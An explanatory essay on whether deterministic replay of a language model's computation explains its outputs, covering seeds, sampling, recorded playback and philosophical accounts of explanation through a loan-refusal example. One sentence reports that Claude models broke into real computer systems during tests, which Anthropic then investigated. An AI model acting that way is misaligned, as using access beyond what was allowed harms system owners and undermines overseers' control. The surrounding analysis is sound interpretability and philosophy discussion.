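# Whether deterministic replay makes an AI model's behaviour explainable

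## What is needed to run a model's computation again

Deterministic replay means repeating a past computation so that it comes out the same. Programmers have long used it to find faults by recording everything a program received from outside, feeding the record back in, and watching the fault happen again. Engineers and researchers now apply it to large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to agents, which are programs that let such a model call tools and act on the results.

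A language model often gives different answers to the same question, but the variation has identifiable sources. In principle, a computer can recompute a given answer exactly from the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the input, the settings and the random numbers used. A bank that can make its software refuse the same loan twice has learned something about the refusal, but people disagree about how much it has learned and whether recomputing an answer explains it.

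### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary from run to run, describes step by step how a model produces a single token. The model's neural network turns each token of the text so far into a list of numbers. It puts these lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which each position takes in information from the positions before it, and produces a probability for each possible next token. This computation is called a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are called activations.

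At the end of the forward pass the network compares the last position's activations, h, with a learned list of numbers w_i for each token i in the vocabulary. The comparison gives the token a score, z_i = w_i · h + b_i, where b_i is a learned constant. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly.

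With the weights, input and numerical conditions held fixed, a forward pass is a fixed series of arithmetic operations. Randomness enters with sampling, when separate software called the decoder picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities. The decoder takes its random numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output only looks random. The generator's starting value, called the seed, determines every number it produces. In the simplest scheme, the decoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, then draws a number in the interval and picks the token whose segment contains it. That token is added to the input for the next forward pass.

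Suppose a loan assistant has processed an application and has one word left to write. The candidates are "approve", "refer" (to a human officer) and "decline". Each is a single token, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The three words have scores of 2.00, 1.39 and 0.70, which at a temperature of 1 become probabilities of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. These probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1, with "approve" covering 0 to 0.55, "refer" 0.55 to 0.85, and "decline" 0.85 to 1. The random number generator draws 0.91, so the assistant answers "decline".

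An investigator who later runs the model with the same weights, application, settings and seed gets the same probabilities, the same random number (0.91) and the same word. The re-run shows that "decline" had a 15 percent chance and was selected, but not why the chance was 15 percent or which facts in the application it depended on.

### Running the model again with the same seed

Hydari and Iqbal give a short proof that a seeded re-run, like the loan investigator's, can reproduce a text of any length. They consider two copies of a model with the same weights, the same decoder, the same text so far and random number generators in the same state. If equal inputs produce equal scores, the copies compute the same probabilities, their generators yield the same draw, and both decoders pick the same token. Each copy adds that token to its text and its generator advances by one step, so the copies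 match again before the next token. By induction, they pick the same token at every step. The tutorial includes a script for testing this on two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, each with its own generator started from the same seed. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) likewise observed exact replay from a model on a local machine that handled one request at a time under a fixed seed.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in 2025 that the condition about equal scores can fail on shared servers, where the same request can produce slightly different numbers from one run to the next. Even when the arithmetic repeats, a seeded re-run requires a record of more than the seed.

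Running the computation again also requires the original settings, including the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the loan assistant's probabilities become roughly 0.73, 0.22 and 0.05, and the same draw of 0.91 falls in the range for "refer". At a temperature of zero, software usually takes the most likely token without a draw, so the answer is "approve". An investigator who has the right seed but the wrong temperature can therefore get a different decision from the one the assistant made.

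The sampling rule also matters. If the decoder had listed the words in reverse order, 0.91 would have landed on "approve". Most modern serving software uses a different rule, according to *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking that a provider ran the model it advertised. Programs such as vLLM, a widely used open-source engine for running language models, draw a separate random number g_i for each token, add T · g_i to the token's score z_i, and pick the token with the highest total. Over many runs this rule, called the Gumbel-Max trick, picks each word as often as the end-to-end scheme does, but in a single run the same seed can lead to a different word.

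The same seed can also produce different numbers in different libraries. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) gave the seed 42 to several common Python libraries. The first number was 0.37 from NumPy's older interface, 0.64 from Python's built-in module and 0.88 from PyTorch. For the loan assistant, those draws would mean "approve", "refer" and "decline". The results differ partly because a seed is a single integer, while a generator's internal state can be far larger. The Mersenne Twister, one of the generators tested, needs 624 integers and a position marker. Bertrand and colleagues therefore advise researchers to save the whole state. Doing so made some of the libraries agree, but PyTorch still produced the same mismatched numbers, so the safest course is to keep the original software too.

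The position in the random stream matters when an investigator resumes a run partway through. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this in a simulated agent environment where tools failed at random, with a fixed script in place of a model. They restored 24 saved states into fresh processes and gave each process the original run's seed. With a tool failure rate of 5 percent, 9 of the 24 continuations departed from the original; with a rate of 20 percent, 20 did. The original run had already used some of its random numbers when each state was saved, but the restored processes started the stream from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position as well, all 24 matched the original. Copies restored from the same saved state had agreed with one another even without the position, so comparing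 only the copies would have missed the fault.

Outsiders often cannot re-run a model with a fixed seed. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate in their decisions, used several hosted models through software that gave no access to the temperature or seed. Readers can inspect those models' decisions in the released records, but nobody can reproduce them bit for bit.

### Playing back a recording

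Agent developers have mostly chosen a less demanding method, recorded replay, which stores what the model returned and does not call the model again. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a typical design. Each time the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step, the software records the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings. During a full replay, each of these steps returns its stored output, while the ordinary program code between them runs again. In tests on six recorded failures, including one in which the program had taken a refund amount from an order number, 20 repetitions gave identical results without calling the model. The tests used a simulated model, so they support the playback mechanism but do not show whether a real model would repeat its outputs.

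*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) uses a similar scheme. The system computes a fingerprint of each full request to the model and stores the response under it. When the program makes the same request during replay, the system returns the stored response. If the prompt has been edited, the request has no match and goes to the model as a new call. Nakajima says that determinism here is a property of replaying an existing log, and does not claim that the agent would do the same thing if run again.

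In the loan case, recorded replay returns "decline" because that output was stored. No forward pass takes place, so the figure of 0.15 is not recomputed, and playback cannot supply the probabilities unless someone stored them at the time. It can show what the rest of the bank's software did after receiving "decline", for instance whether it skipped a check that should have sent the case to an officer. Chawla and Koul's record likewise keeps the input and output of a call and omits the computation inside it.

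### Recovering the activations

An investigator who wants to see that inner work can feed the recorded tokens back through the model, a procedure Karvonen and colleagues describe as part of their verification method. The investigator joins the original input and the model's output into one sequence and runs a forward pass over it, which yields the activations and scores at every position at once. This is often three to five times as fast as generation, because the output already exists and the model doesn't have to produce it one token at a time.

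Recomputing activations doesn't require the random seed. The activations at any position depend on the weights and the tokens up to that position. A random draw can affect later activations only by determining which token is added to the text, and the record already contains that token. In the loan case, the activations behind the three probabilities were computed before the draw. Any draw of 0.85 or higher would have added the same word, "decline", and led to the same later activations.

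The seed is still useful for checking that sampling produced the recorded token. Suppose someone had changed "decline" to "approve" in the bank's records. Recomputation would give "approve" its 55 percent and produce a complete set of activations for the altered text, with no sign of the change. With the seed, an investigator could recover the draw of 0.91 and see that it does not yield "approve". Karvonen and colleagues point out more generally that matching activations show that a sequence and its activations belong together, but not whether the model generated the sequence.

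The record must hold the tokens themselves, which software stores as ID numbers, because a readable transcript may not be enough. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* explains that a model can produce a string as one set of tokens, while software that later splits the same string may produce another. Replaying the new tokens would then give activations for a sequence the model never processed. In multi-turn conversations, many engines also rebuild the prompt from saved messages at every call, which can trim spaces, alter tool calls or silently drop the model's earlier reasoning (LMSYS, 2026).

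An agent's input also includes whatever it received from external sources. If the loan assistant consulted a credit file, the file's contents on that day are part of the computation, and fixing the seed does not prevent them from changing later. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) therefore recommends that researchers keep the prompts and responses, along with a trace of each tool call, including its arguments and result.

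| Procedure | What the record must hold | What the investigator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded re-run | Weights; exact input tokens, including tool results; temperature and other settings; sampling code; the generator's type and full state; software and hardware versions | The same probabilities, draws and tokens, if the arithmetic repeats |
| Recorded replay | Every model and tool response, with the request that led to it; the surrounding program | The same responses, and the program's handling of them |
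| Recomputing activations | Weights; exact tokens of the input and the output | Activations and scores at every position |

Resampling also uses a recorded run. An investigator restarts the model from a point in the run many times, with fresh randomness each time, and does not aim to reproduce the original result. In 2026, Anthropic combined resampling with an analysis of activations to investigate how its Claude models had come to break into real computer systems during tests.

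### What there is to explain

Reproducing an output means getting the same tokens from the model again. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) borrows a distinction from high-performance computing between runs that agree in their final results and runs that agree at every step. A re-run with the same seed can match the final result without matching every step, because the random draw may select the same token even when the probabilities differ slightly. Recorded replay reproduces the behaviour of the program around the model, but it copies the model's output from the recording instead of computing it again.

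Explaining an output means correctly answering a stated question about why the model produced it, although philosophers disagree about what such an answer must contain. Understanding is a state of the person who receives the answer. A loan officer who understands the refusal, for example, can predict how the assistant would treat the same applicant with a higher income.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that a record of the input, the outside systems involved and the check that the result passed is enough to trace why an organisation adopted the result, without repeating the model's internal work. Such a record may well explain why the bank sent a letter of refusal, but it does not settle whether running the computation again explains why "decline" had the probability it had and why the word appeared.

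Some people hold that replay explains a model's refusal because the recomputation contains every step that led from the application to the refusal. Others reply that repeating the steps explains nothing useful, since watching billions of multiplications give the same results twice doesn't show what the refusal depended on. A third, more practical view is that replay is a tool for testing explanations. An investigator restores the computation to the point just before the refusal, changes one thing, and sees whether the outcome changes.

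## The view that a complete recomputation is already an explanation

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) makes the most developed case for counting a full account of a network's arithmetic as an explanation of its output. It responds to a common worry that doctors have the least reason to trust the most accurate medical AI, because accurate neural networks have to be complex and complex networks are hard to explain. The paper argues that complexity doesn't make a network's outputs any less explainable. On its account, the explanations already exist, but people don't understand them.

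Their example is an image classifier, and they do not discuss seeds or sampling. But a seeded re-run repeats the kind of calculation they count as an explanation. If their argument works, it should also apply to the bank's refusal, once the calculation includes the random draw.

### Explaining by deduction

The argument rests on a 1948 account of scientific explanation by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. In *The Logic of Explanation*, they held that science should answer "why?" as well as "what?", and that an explanation is an argument. Its conclusion, the explanandum, is a sentence describing what happened, and its premises together form the explanans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, the premises must be true, the conclusion must follow logically from them, and at least one premise must be a law of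 nature without which the conclusion would not follow. Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological account, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". For example, an astronomer can explain the position of Mars on a given night by deducing it from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the planet's earlier position and velocity.

Erasmus and colleagues apply the account to a classifier that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to assess the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and sorts each mammogram into one of four categories, from fatty to dense. Its developers trained it on 41,479 mammograms, and in the clinic its four-way classifications matched the experts' 90 percent of the time. To explain why it classified a particular image as dense, one lists the architecture, every weight and connection, the numbers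 that encode the image, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable class. The classification follows deductively from these. Working through the deduction means multiplying, adding and comparing numbers layer by layer, as the network does in a forward pass.

In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), Páez objects that this explanation contains no laws. Hempel ruled out any statement that merely sums up a finite number of particular facts, and a list of weights looks like such a summary. But the list does support the general claim that, for any image, including images nobody has taken yet, the network will return whatever class its arithmetic yields. It is hard to settle whether such a narrow regularity counts as a law, because no definition of a law is generally accepted, and some philosophers think that generalisations too narrow to be laws can still explain. So the classifier fits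 Hempel's account awkwardly, but the deduction itself is valid.

Páez also argues that nobody can check whether the premises are true, since many different sets of weights would predict almost equally well and the hidden layers cannot be inspected. This is often true for a patient or a loan applicant, but the organisation that runs the model has the weights in a file and can read every intermediate number, so it does not have to infer them from the model's behaviour. The demand for true premises still matters for replay, because a re-run with slightly different weights may also end in "decline". That re-run would be a valid deduction from false premises, which on Hempel's account explains nothing.

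### Why complexity is supposed to make no difference

A deduction with millions of premises is still a deduction. Erasmus and colleagues generalise this point into what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which holds that a thing remains just as explainable however complex its explanation becomes. They defend the thesis separately for four accounts of explanation.

The proof is short for the deductive-nomological account. If an event x follows from a law L and some facts E, and a longer list of laws, L₁ to Lₙ, together entails L, then x also follows from the longer list and E. For example, someone might explain why a steel ball rolled across a table by citing a nearby magnet and the law that magnets attract iron and steel. Adding the distance, the friction and the laws of motion makes the explanation harder to understand, but the laws and facts still entail the ball's movement.

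Irrelevant premises are a harder problem for this view. All salt dissolves in water, including salt that a witch has hexed by touching it with her wand. Erasmus and colleagues accept that adding the hex to an explanation of why some salt dissolved makes the explanation worse, but they hold that it remains an explanation. Many philosophers disagree. "All hexed salt dissolves" is true and seems lawlike, so one can deduce from it that a hexed sample will dissolve, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the deduction does not explain why the sample dissolved. Erasmus and colleagues answer that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way the hex is. That is plausible for the network as a whole, but less so for a single output. In the loan case, any draw of 0.85 or more would have produced "decline", so the exact value of 0.91 made no difference.

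Hempel's inductive-statistical account covers events that laws make probable but not certain. If penicillin usually cures a streptococcus infection and a patient took penicillin, those two facts explain the recovery by making it likely. Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain why the breast classifier is accurate, not why it classified a particular image as it did. In their explanation, the training procedure and data make it probable that the classifier's outputs are right. Páez replies that this changes what is being explained, because Hempel meant to explain individual events.

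The indefeasibility thesis is weakest for statistical explanations. Erasmus and colleagues say that new statistical facts may change the support for the conclusion from p to p ± c, but that the inference is still inductive and therefore still an explanation, though perhaps a less successful one. Hempel, however, required the probability to be high. Suppose that 90 percent of patients given penicillin recover quickly, but a test shows that a patient who did so had a resistant strain, from which only 10 percent recover quickly. On Hempel's terms, the fuller information no longer explains the recovery. Extra detail can therefore destroy a statistical explanation, but it does so by changing the probability, not by adding more premises than a person can follow.

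On the philosopher Wesley Salmon's causal-mechanical account, explaining an event means tracing the causal processes that led to it and the interactions between them, rather than constructing an argument. A causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. In an interaction, two processes meet and change each other, as colliding cars do. Adding detail makes the trace longer, but on this account it still explains the event. Erasmus and colleagues apply the account to the classifier by treating the operations of the layers as processes and the signals between nodes as interactions. Páez objects that nodes pass numbers rather than physical marks, so the causal language is only an analogy, and that the real causes are in the hardware, where each run uses different physical parts.

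This objection is stronger against replay than against the original example. A re-run on another processor is a second causal process that resembles the first, and on Salmon's account it can at best help someone describe the original. A deduction avoids this difficulty because it holds whichever machine works it out. The view that replay explains a model's behaviour is therefore easier to defend on Hempel's account than on Salmon's.

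The new mechanists, a later group of philosophers, explain a phenomenon by identifying the entities and activities that regularly produce it, with no gaps between start and finish. Biologists explain how a protein is made in this way, from when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome to when the protein is released. In the classifier, the entities are nodes and layers, the activity is signalling, and the process runs from image data to a category. Erasmus and colleagues leave out the circuits because mechanists usually stop at whatever level a discipline treats as basic. A mechanism can have any number of parts. They add that a network with loops can be unrolled into a sequence. The same goes for a language model, which performs one forward pass for each token it writes.

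Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis on all four accounts of explanation but rejects it on a fifth, which ties explanation to unifying many phenomena. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that an explanation doesn't have to be good to count as one: "Unimpressive explanations are still explanations."

### Adding the seed

The breast classifier always picks its most probable class, so its output follows from the weights and the image alone. Most language models sample, so deducing their output requires further premises. Erasmus and colleagues did not extend their argument to models that sample, but it applies to them with little change.

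In the bank's case, "decline" follows with certainty from the model's weights and the application once the premises also include the temperature, the decoder's rule for picking a word, and the random number generator's algorithm and state.

Without the generator's state, an investigator can deduce only that "decline" had a probability of 0.15. The refusal then has no explanation on Hempel's statistical account, because the premises made it unlikely and supported "approve", at 0.55, far better. On the more lenient wording of Erasmus and colleagues, it has a poor explanation. The investigator can still explain why "decline" had a 15 percent chance by deducing that probability from the weights and the application, without the seed. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar proposal about radioactive decay, on which quantum mechanics explains the probability that an atom will decay but not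 the individual decay.

Salmon disagreed with Hempel about improbable events. He held that an explanation must give the correct probabilities and include every factor that affects them, but that a high probability does not make it better. The same information would therefore explain "decline" as well as it would have explained "approve", whichever was more likely. However, Salmon's reasoning concerns truly indeterministic processes, in which no further fact separates one outcome from the other. In ordinary sampling software, the state of the random number generator is such a fact. So even on Salmon's view, an account of this refusal that omits the seed leaves out something relevant. If the bank failed to record the seed, the deductive explanation exists in principle but nobody can state it.

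Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), pointed out that the state of a deterministic system can be explained by its state at any earlier time, so the same event has indefinitely many explanations. The refusal follows from recomputing every layer, but it follows just as strictly from the last step alone, which needs only the three final scores, the temperature, the decoder's rule and the draw. Both deductions are complete in Hempel's sense, because the conclusion, exactly as stated, follows from the premises. The longer deduction also explains the scores, but it takes the weights as given. Hempel thought it a mistake to ask for an explanation that leaves nothing unexplained, because each premise would then need its own explanation, without end. A replay can therefore be complete without explaining how training produced the weights.

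### Explanation without understanding

Many people would say that a list of millions of weights explains nothing to anybody. Some philosophers similarly hold a pragmatic account of explanation, which requires an explanation to suit its audience and give them understanding. The deduction for the mammogram would fail that test for almost any radiologist or patient.

Erasmus and colleagues answer by separating explanation from understanding. Drawing on recent philosophy, they argue that to understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and also meet a further condition that does not depend on the explanation alone. Philosophers disagree about this condition. Henk de Regt proposes an ability to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations, and Michael Strevens proposes a psychological state of "grasping" the explanation. On either view, an engineer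 may understand an explanation that a radiologist does not. People can explain things they do not yet understand, as students often do, so an explanation can be too complex for someone to understand and still be an explanation.

They also reply to the pragmatists that people can choose whichever account of explanation suits their purpose without including the audience in the definition. Their other reply is that the pragmatists keep the same basic structure of premises, conclusion and a link between them, and only add requirements to it.

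Hempel had already defended the separation by comparing explanation with mathematical proof. Whether an argument convinces somebody depends on that person's training and standards, but mathematicians also need a notion of proof that does not depend on the reader, and Hempel wanted the same for explanation. The comparison suits replay well because some proofs are also too long for anyone to hold in mind. One example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map. A computer carried out the steps, much as one does in a re-run.

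This is a good reply to anyone who argues that a recomputation cannot be an explanation because nobody understands it. It is weaker against someone who uses "explanation" to mean whatever produces understanding, since the disagreement is then about the word. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, a review of the debate, Beisbart and Räz (2022) call the distinction that Erasmus and colleagues draw "rather stipulative". They point out that computer scientists work hard to make models explainable, which suggests that explainability is not trivial. As Beisbart and Räz see it, these researchers start with a model whose behaviour they want to understand, not with an explanation they want to make clearer.

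### Making an explanation easier to understand

Erasmus and colleagues describe the same research differently. They define interpretation as using one explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. On this definition, a replay is the explanation to be interpreted, and interpretation begins once somebody finds the replay too hard to follow.

A partial interpretation keeps some of the original explanation, for instance by reaching the same conclusion through a shorter deduction. A total interpretation changes every part of it. For example, someone might find that an unexplained variable v stands for "radiologically white tissue" and rewrite the premises, the deduction and the conclusion accordingly.

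Interpretations can also be local, covering only some of the original cases. If a network has learned to compute |x|, the size of a number regardless of its sign, the simpler rule f(x) = x gives the same results for positive inputs. Approximate interpretations replace the network's function with a simpler one, such as a small decision tree, whose outputs stay close to the original. In the loan case, a statement that the chance of "decline" rises with debt for applicants similar to this one would be both local and approximate.

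Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that a decision tree that closely approximates a useful network tends to become very large, and that the gain in understanding shrinks as the accuracy improves. The trade-off they set out to remove, between accuracy and explanation, therefore returns as one between accuracy and understanding. In replay, a recomputation may match the original to the last digit, but a summary that a loan officer can use will usually be inexact, and somebody has to check it separately. Erasmus and colleagues also leave it to other research to establish what a particular user finds understandable, so their theory cannot determine which interpretations succeed.

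The separation is less reassuring about trust than Erasmus and colleagues suggest. They conclude that if trust requires only explainability, accurate networks are no cause for worry, because they are as explainable as simple ones. But one classifier of breast images might respond to the tissue while another responds to a label that one hospital prints on its images. Each classifier's verdict follows deductively from its weights and the pixels, and the two deductions are equally complete. A doctor who has both deductions still doesn't know which classifier to trust. To discover that one relies on the label, the doctor needs the kind of local interpretation that Erasmus and colleagues describe, which identifies the features of an image that would change the verdict if altered.

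## The view that repeating every step explains nothing by itself

Critics of replay can accept that a network's output follows from its weights and input, but still deny that repeating the calculation explains the output. Some object that the calculation is too long, and some that it takes too many separate facts for granted. Others say that it does not identify which facts mattered, or that it leaves the network's learned method unknown. Length is the objection people raise first, but it is probably the weakest.

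### Too many steps for a person to follow

In a language model that uses all its weights for every token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 8 billion weights therefore performs about 16 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation a second without stopping would need about 500 years to complete them. The model has to process the whole loan application before it can write "decline", so if the application is 1,000 tokens long, the person would need about half a million years.

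In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take its input and its weights and step through every calculation behind the output in reasonable time. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" is subjective, but thought that human limits confine the vagueness to several orders of magnitude. A person would need more than four million hours to step through one token from the 8-billion-weight model, so it fails the standard on any reading of "reasonable". Researchers still use the standard. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models that people regard as interpretable, keeps decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth, meaning the number of yes-or-no questions between the input and the answer.

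Lipton did not think the standard counts against neural networks in particular, since a very deep decision tree, or a weighted sum with a huge number of inputs, can be harder to follow than a compact network. Lipton also distinguished the size of a model from the work needed to produce one output. A tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen questions to classify one applicant, so a person could easily replay that decision even if they could not understand the whole tree. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that following one such path tells a person little about the whole. In some programs, the only path a person can follow may be one that immediately stops with an error message.

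Length alone does not settle whether a replay explains a decision. A computer can repeat and check the 16 billion operations in well under a second, and according to the indefeasibility thesis, an explanation remains an explanation however long it gets. Shortening the calculation would not satisfy the critics either. Suppose the bank used a network with only 60 weights. A loan officer with a calculator could replay a refusal in about two minutes, get "decline", and still be unable to say whether a missed payment or a low income had counted against the applicant. Creel similarly argues that even if people could check every step of a large program by hand, they might not understand how the steps work together or how much each one contributed.

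### Explaining many facts with few premises

One thing that repeating every step may lack is economy. Prasetya's objection to Erasmus and colleagues uses the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of explanation, on which science explains by deriving many different facts from the same few patterns of argument. Each pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. In Newton's mechanics, the blanks take masses, positions, velocities and forces, and the same pattern yields the orbits of planets, the paths of projectiles and the rise of the tides. A set of patterns explains better if it covers a wider range of facts and needs fewer kinds of premise. The instructions must also be strict. Otherwise, a form such as "All A are B; this is an A; so this is a B" would count as highly unifying, since almost anything fits it.

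Prasetya applies these tests to the breast-density classifier. Its filling instructions are strict, because the blanks in the first layer accept only the numbers that encode the image. But its range is narrow, since the network only grades breast tissue, and its premises include every weight. Prasetya says it would be gerrymandering to join all the weights into one sentence and count that as a single premise. The classifier would do better on Kitcher's account only if its weights could be derived from a smaller set of principles.

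Because a language model has 8 billion weights, the complaint about the number of premises is much stronger. The complaint about range is much weaker, since the same weights produce loan decisions, poems and computer programs, although every fact covered is still an output of that one model.

Erasmus and Brunet grant that a description of one network may explain only that network's outputs, and that adding it can make a body of theory less unified. They reply that unification is a property of whole theories, while the accounts they had defended concern single arguments. A derivation from a less unified theory is still a derivation, and Kitcher himself held that all explanation is in a certain sense deductive. They add that research on neural networks does unify. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights step by step to reduce a network's errors, is used to analyse many systems,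 and the design behind the breast classifier can also be used to sort photographs into more than 1,000 categories.

Kitcher's account excludes the deduction about hexed salt because a better set of patterns, in which all salt dissolves, covers hexed and ordinary salt alike. If derivations from worse sets still explain, as the first reply claims, then the hex explains too. Erasmus and Brunet can accept that, since Erasmus and colleagues had already accepted the hexed salt as a poor explanation, but they then give up the part of Kitcher's account that made it an alternative to Hempel's. The point about gradient descent is sound but gives replay little support, because gradient descent explains something that many networks have in common, and nobody learns it by recomputing one refusal.

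Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a related view from interpretability research, which looks inside trained networks for mechanisms that people can understand. They follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in linking understanding to compression. On this view, someone understands a set of observations if they have a shorter account from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. For a swinging pendulum, an equation and a starting position can replace a long table of later positions. Being short is not enough, however, since a zip file is shorter than the original document and it is not obvious that having it helps anyone understand the document better.

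Ayonrinde and Jaburi also discuss something very close to replay, which they call the "straightforward explanation". For any network f that turns an input x into an output y, one can always write out the whole computation as a formal proof that f(x) = y. They call this an explanation, but typically not a good one, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want explanations stated in terms of the features that the network has learned to detect, and they require the intermediate values that an explanation predicts to closely match the network's activations at each layer. An explanation that predicts the right outputs but the wrong intermediate values fails. An investigator can get the activations by recomputing them, so the full trace of the computation is useful for checking explanations even where it is a bad explanation itself.

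Researchers don't yet know whether large networks can be described briefly. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubted that they can in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and researchers understand those lines. After training, they also have all of the network's millions of weights and can inspect anything it computes, yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, so far at least, people need a compact description of a network before they can meaningfully understand it.

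Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, where adding more rules to any small set would still improve play a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that recognising objects is more like Go, because the world is full of facts that do not follow from one another. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a principle. At the time, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed versions were unreadable. Lillicrap and Kording therefore recommend studying how networks learn instead of what they have learned. That might tell a bank how its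 model got its weights, but it is a poor way to explain a particular refusal.

Some later evidence is more encouraging. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network that seems to have only memorised its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall at the same time, as if a compact method had replaced a long list of answers. Researchers first saw grokking in small networks trained on tasks such as arithmetic, so it does not show that a large model's knowledge of balloons would compress.

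Grokking, in which a network goes from memorising training answers to using a general method, illustrates a weakness of replay. The network has the same number of weights before and after this change, so a replay takes the same number of operations, and on a training example it ends in the same answer. The two traces contain different numbers, but an investigator who checked only that each was complete and ended correctly would not detect the change.

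### Why this answer and not another

People who ask why a model gave an answer usually have an alternative in mind, but a replay produces the same list of operations whatever that alternative is. In the loan case, an engineer might ask why the assistant wrote "decline" when "refer" was twice as likely. The answer is that the random draw fell outside the range for "refer". The applicant might ask why the bank refused her when it approved her neighbour, and the answer to that depends on how the two applications differed.

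The deduction does rule out the alternatives, as a defender of replay can point out. The decoder picks exactly one word, so premises that entail "decline" also entail that the word was not "approve" or "refer". But the premises are the same whether someone asks why the word was not "approve" or why it was not "refer", and the deduction does not show which of them would have had to be different, which is what the engineer and the applicant were asking.

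Creel makes this point about neural networks that classify images. A person with the image and the weights could in principle trace every neuron's response through the layers and predict the result, at least for a smaller network. Without further analysis, the person still wouldn't know why the network had classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron had contributed.

For the last step of a language model, the trace does give some of this information. The score for "decline" is a sum, so anyone can read off how much each of the final activations added or subtracted. Earlier layers are harder because their effects do not simply add up. Suppose a much simpler program declines anyone who has missed a payment or whose income is below a set limit, and an applicant meets both conditions. The record of the run contains both facts and the word "decline". Changing either fact alone would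 not have changed the result, but changing both would have. To divide the responsibility between them, an investigator has to decide which changes to consider, and the record does not include these alternatives. A person who knows the program's rule can immediately work out from it what would have happened in each case, but for a large network the practical way to find out is to run it again with something changed.

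Finding the fact that mattered may not be enough to explain a model's behaviour either. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, use the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that when they stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the picture as a phone. Nobody had expected this from ordinary reliability tests. A method that highlights the influential parts of a picture would pick out the label, but Kästner and Crook argue that this does not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. A wider study of the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which let researchers easily explain the mistake and predict others like it.

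A replay of the apple picture would include the activity of those neurons, but it would not show that they respond to text as well as to images. Finding that out requires comparing their activity across many inputs, and a complete trace of one run gives only one value for each neuron.

### Knowing a run without knowing the algorithm

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, which help identify what kind of knowledge a replay provides. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

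Replay gives the bank's engineers run transparency. They may also know the training algorithm and be able to read all the code, but the training algorithm differs from the method the trained network uses to turn an application into a score. Creel notes that machine learning involves both kinds of algorithm, and that even people who can trace every neuron in a deep network usually don't know the method it uses.

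The philosopher Paul Humphreys suggested that people would understand a complex simulation if they could break it down into steps that were each acceptable, alone and in combination. Creel replies that almost any program can be broken down this way, but its overall algorithm may still be obscure. In climate models, for instance, programmers add local fixes that make the software work but have no basis in theory. Each fix may be readable, but together they can alter the algorithm the model was supposed to follow. A neural network has no such fixes, but its units are so small, simple and numerous that a map of them would not help much.

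Run transparency is still useful, and Creel gives two cases in which the other kinds of transparency would miss the fault. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data, which nobody could discover by reading the program. Software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend often uses the number of earlier arrests, and where police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, that bias in the data also biases the scores.

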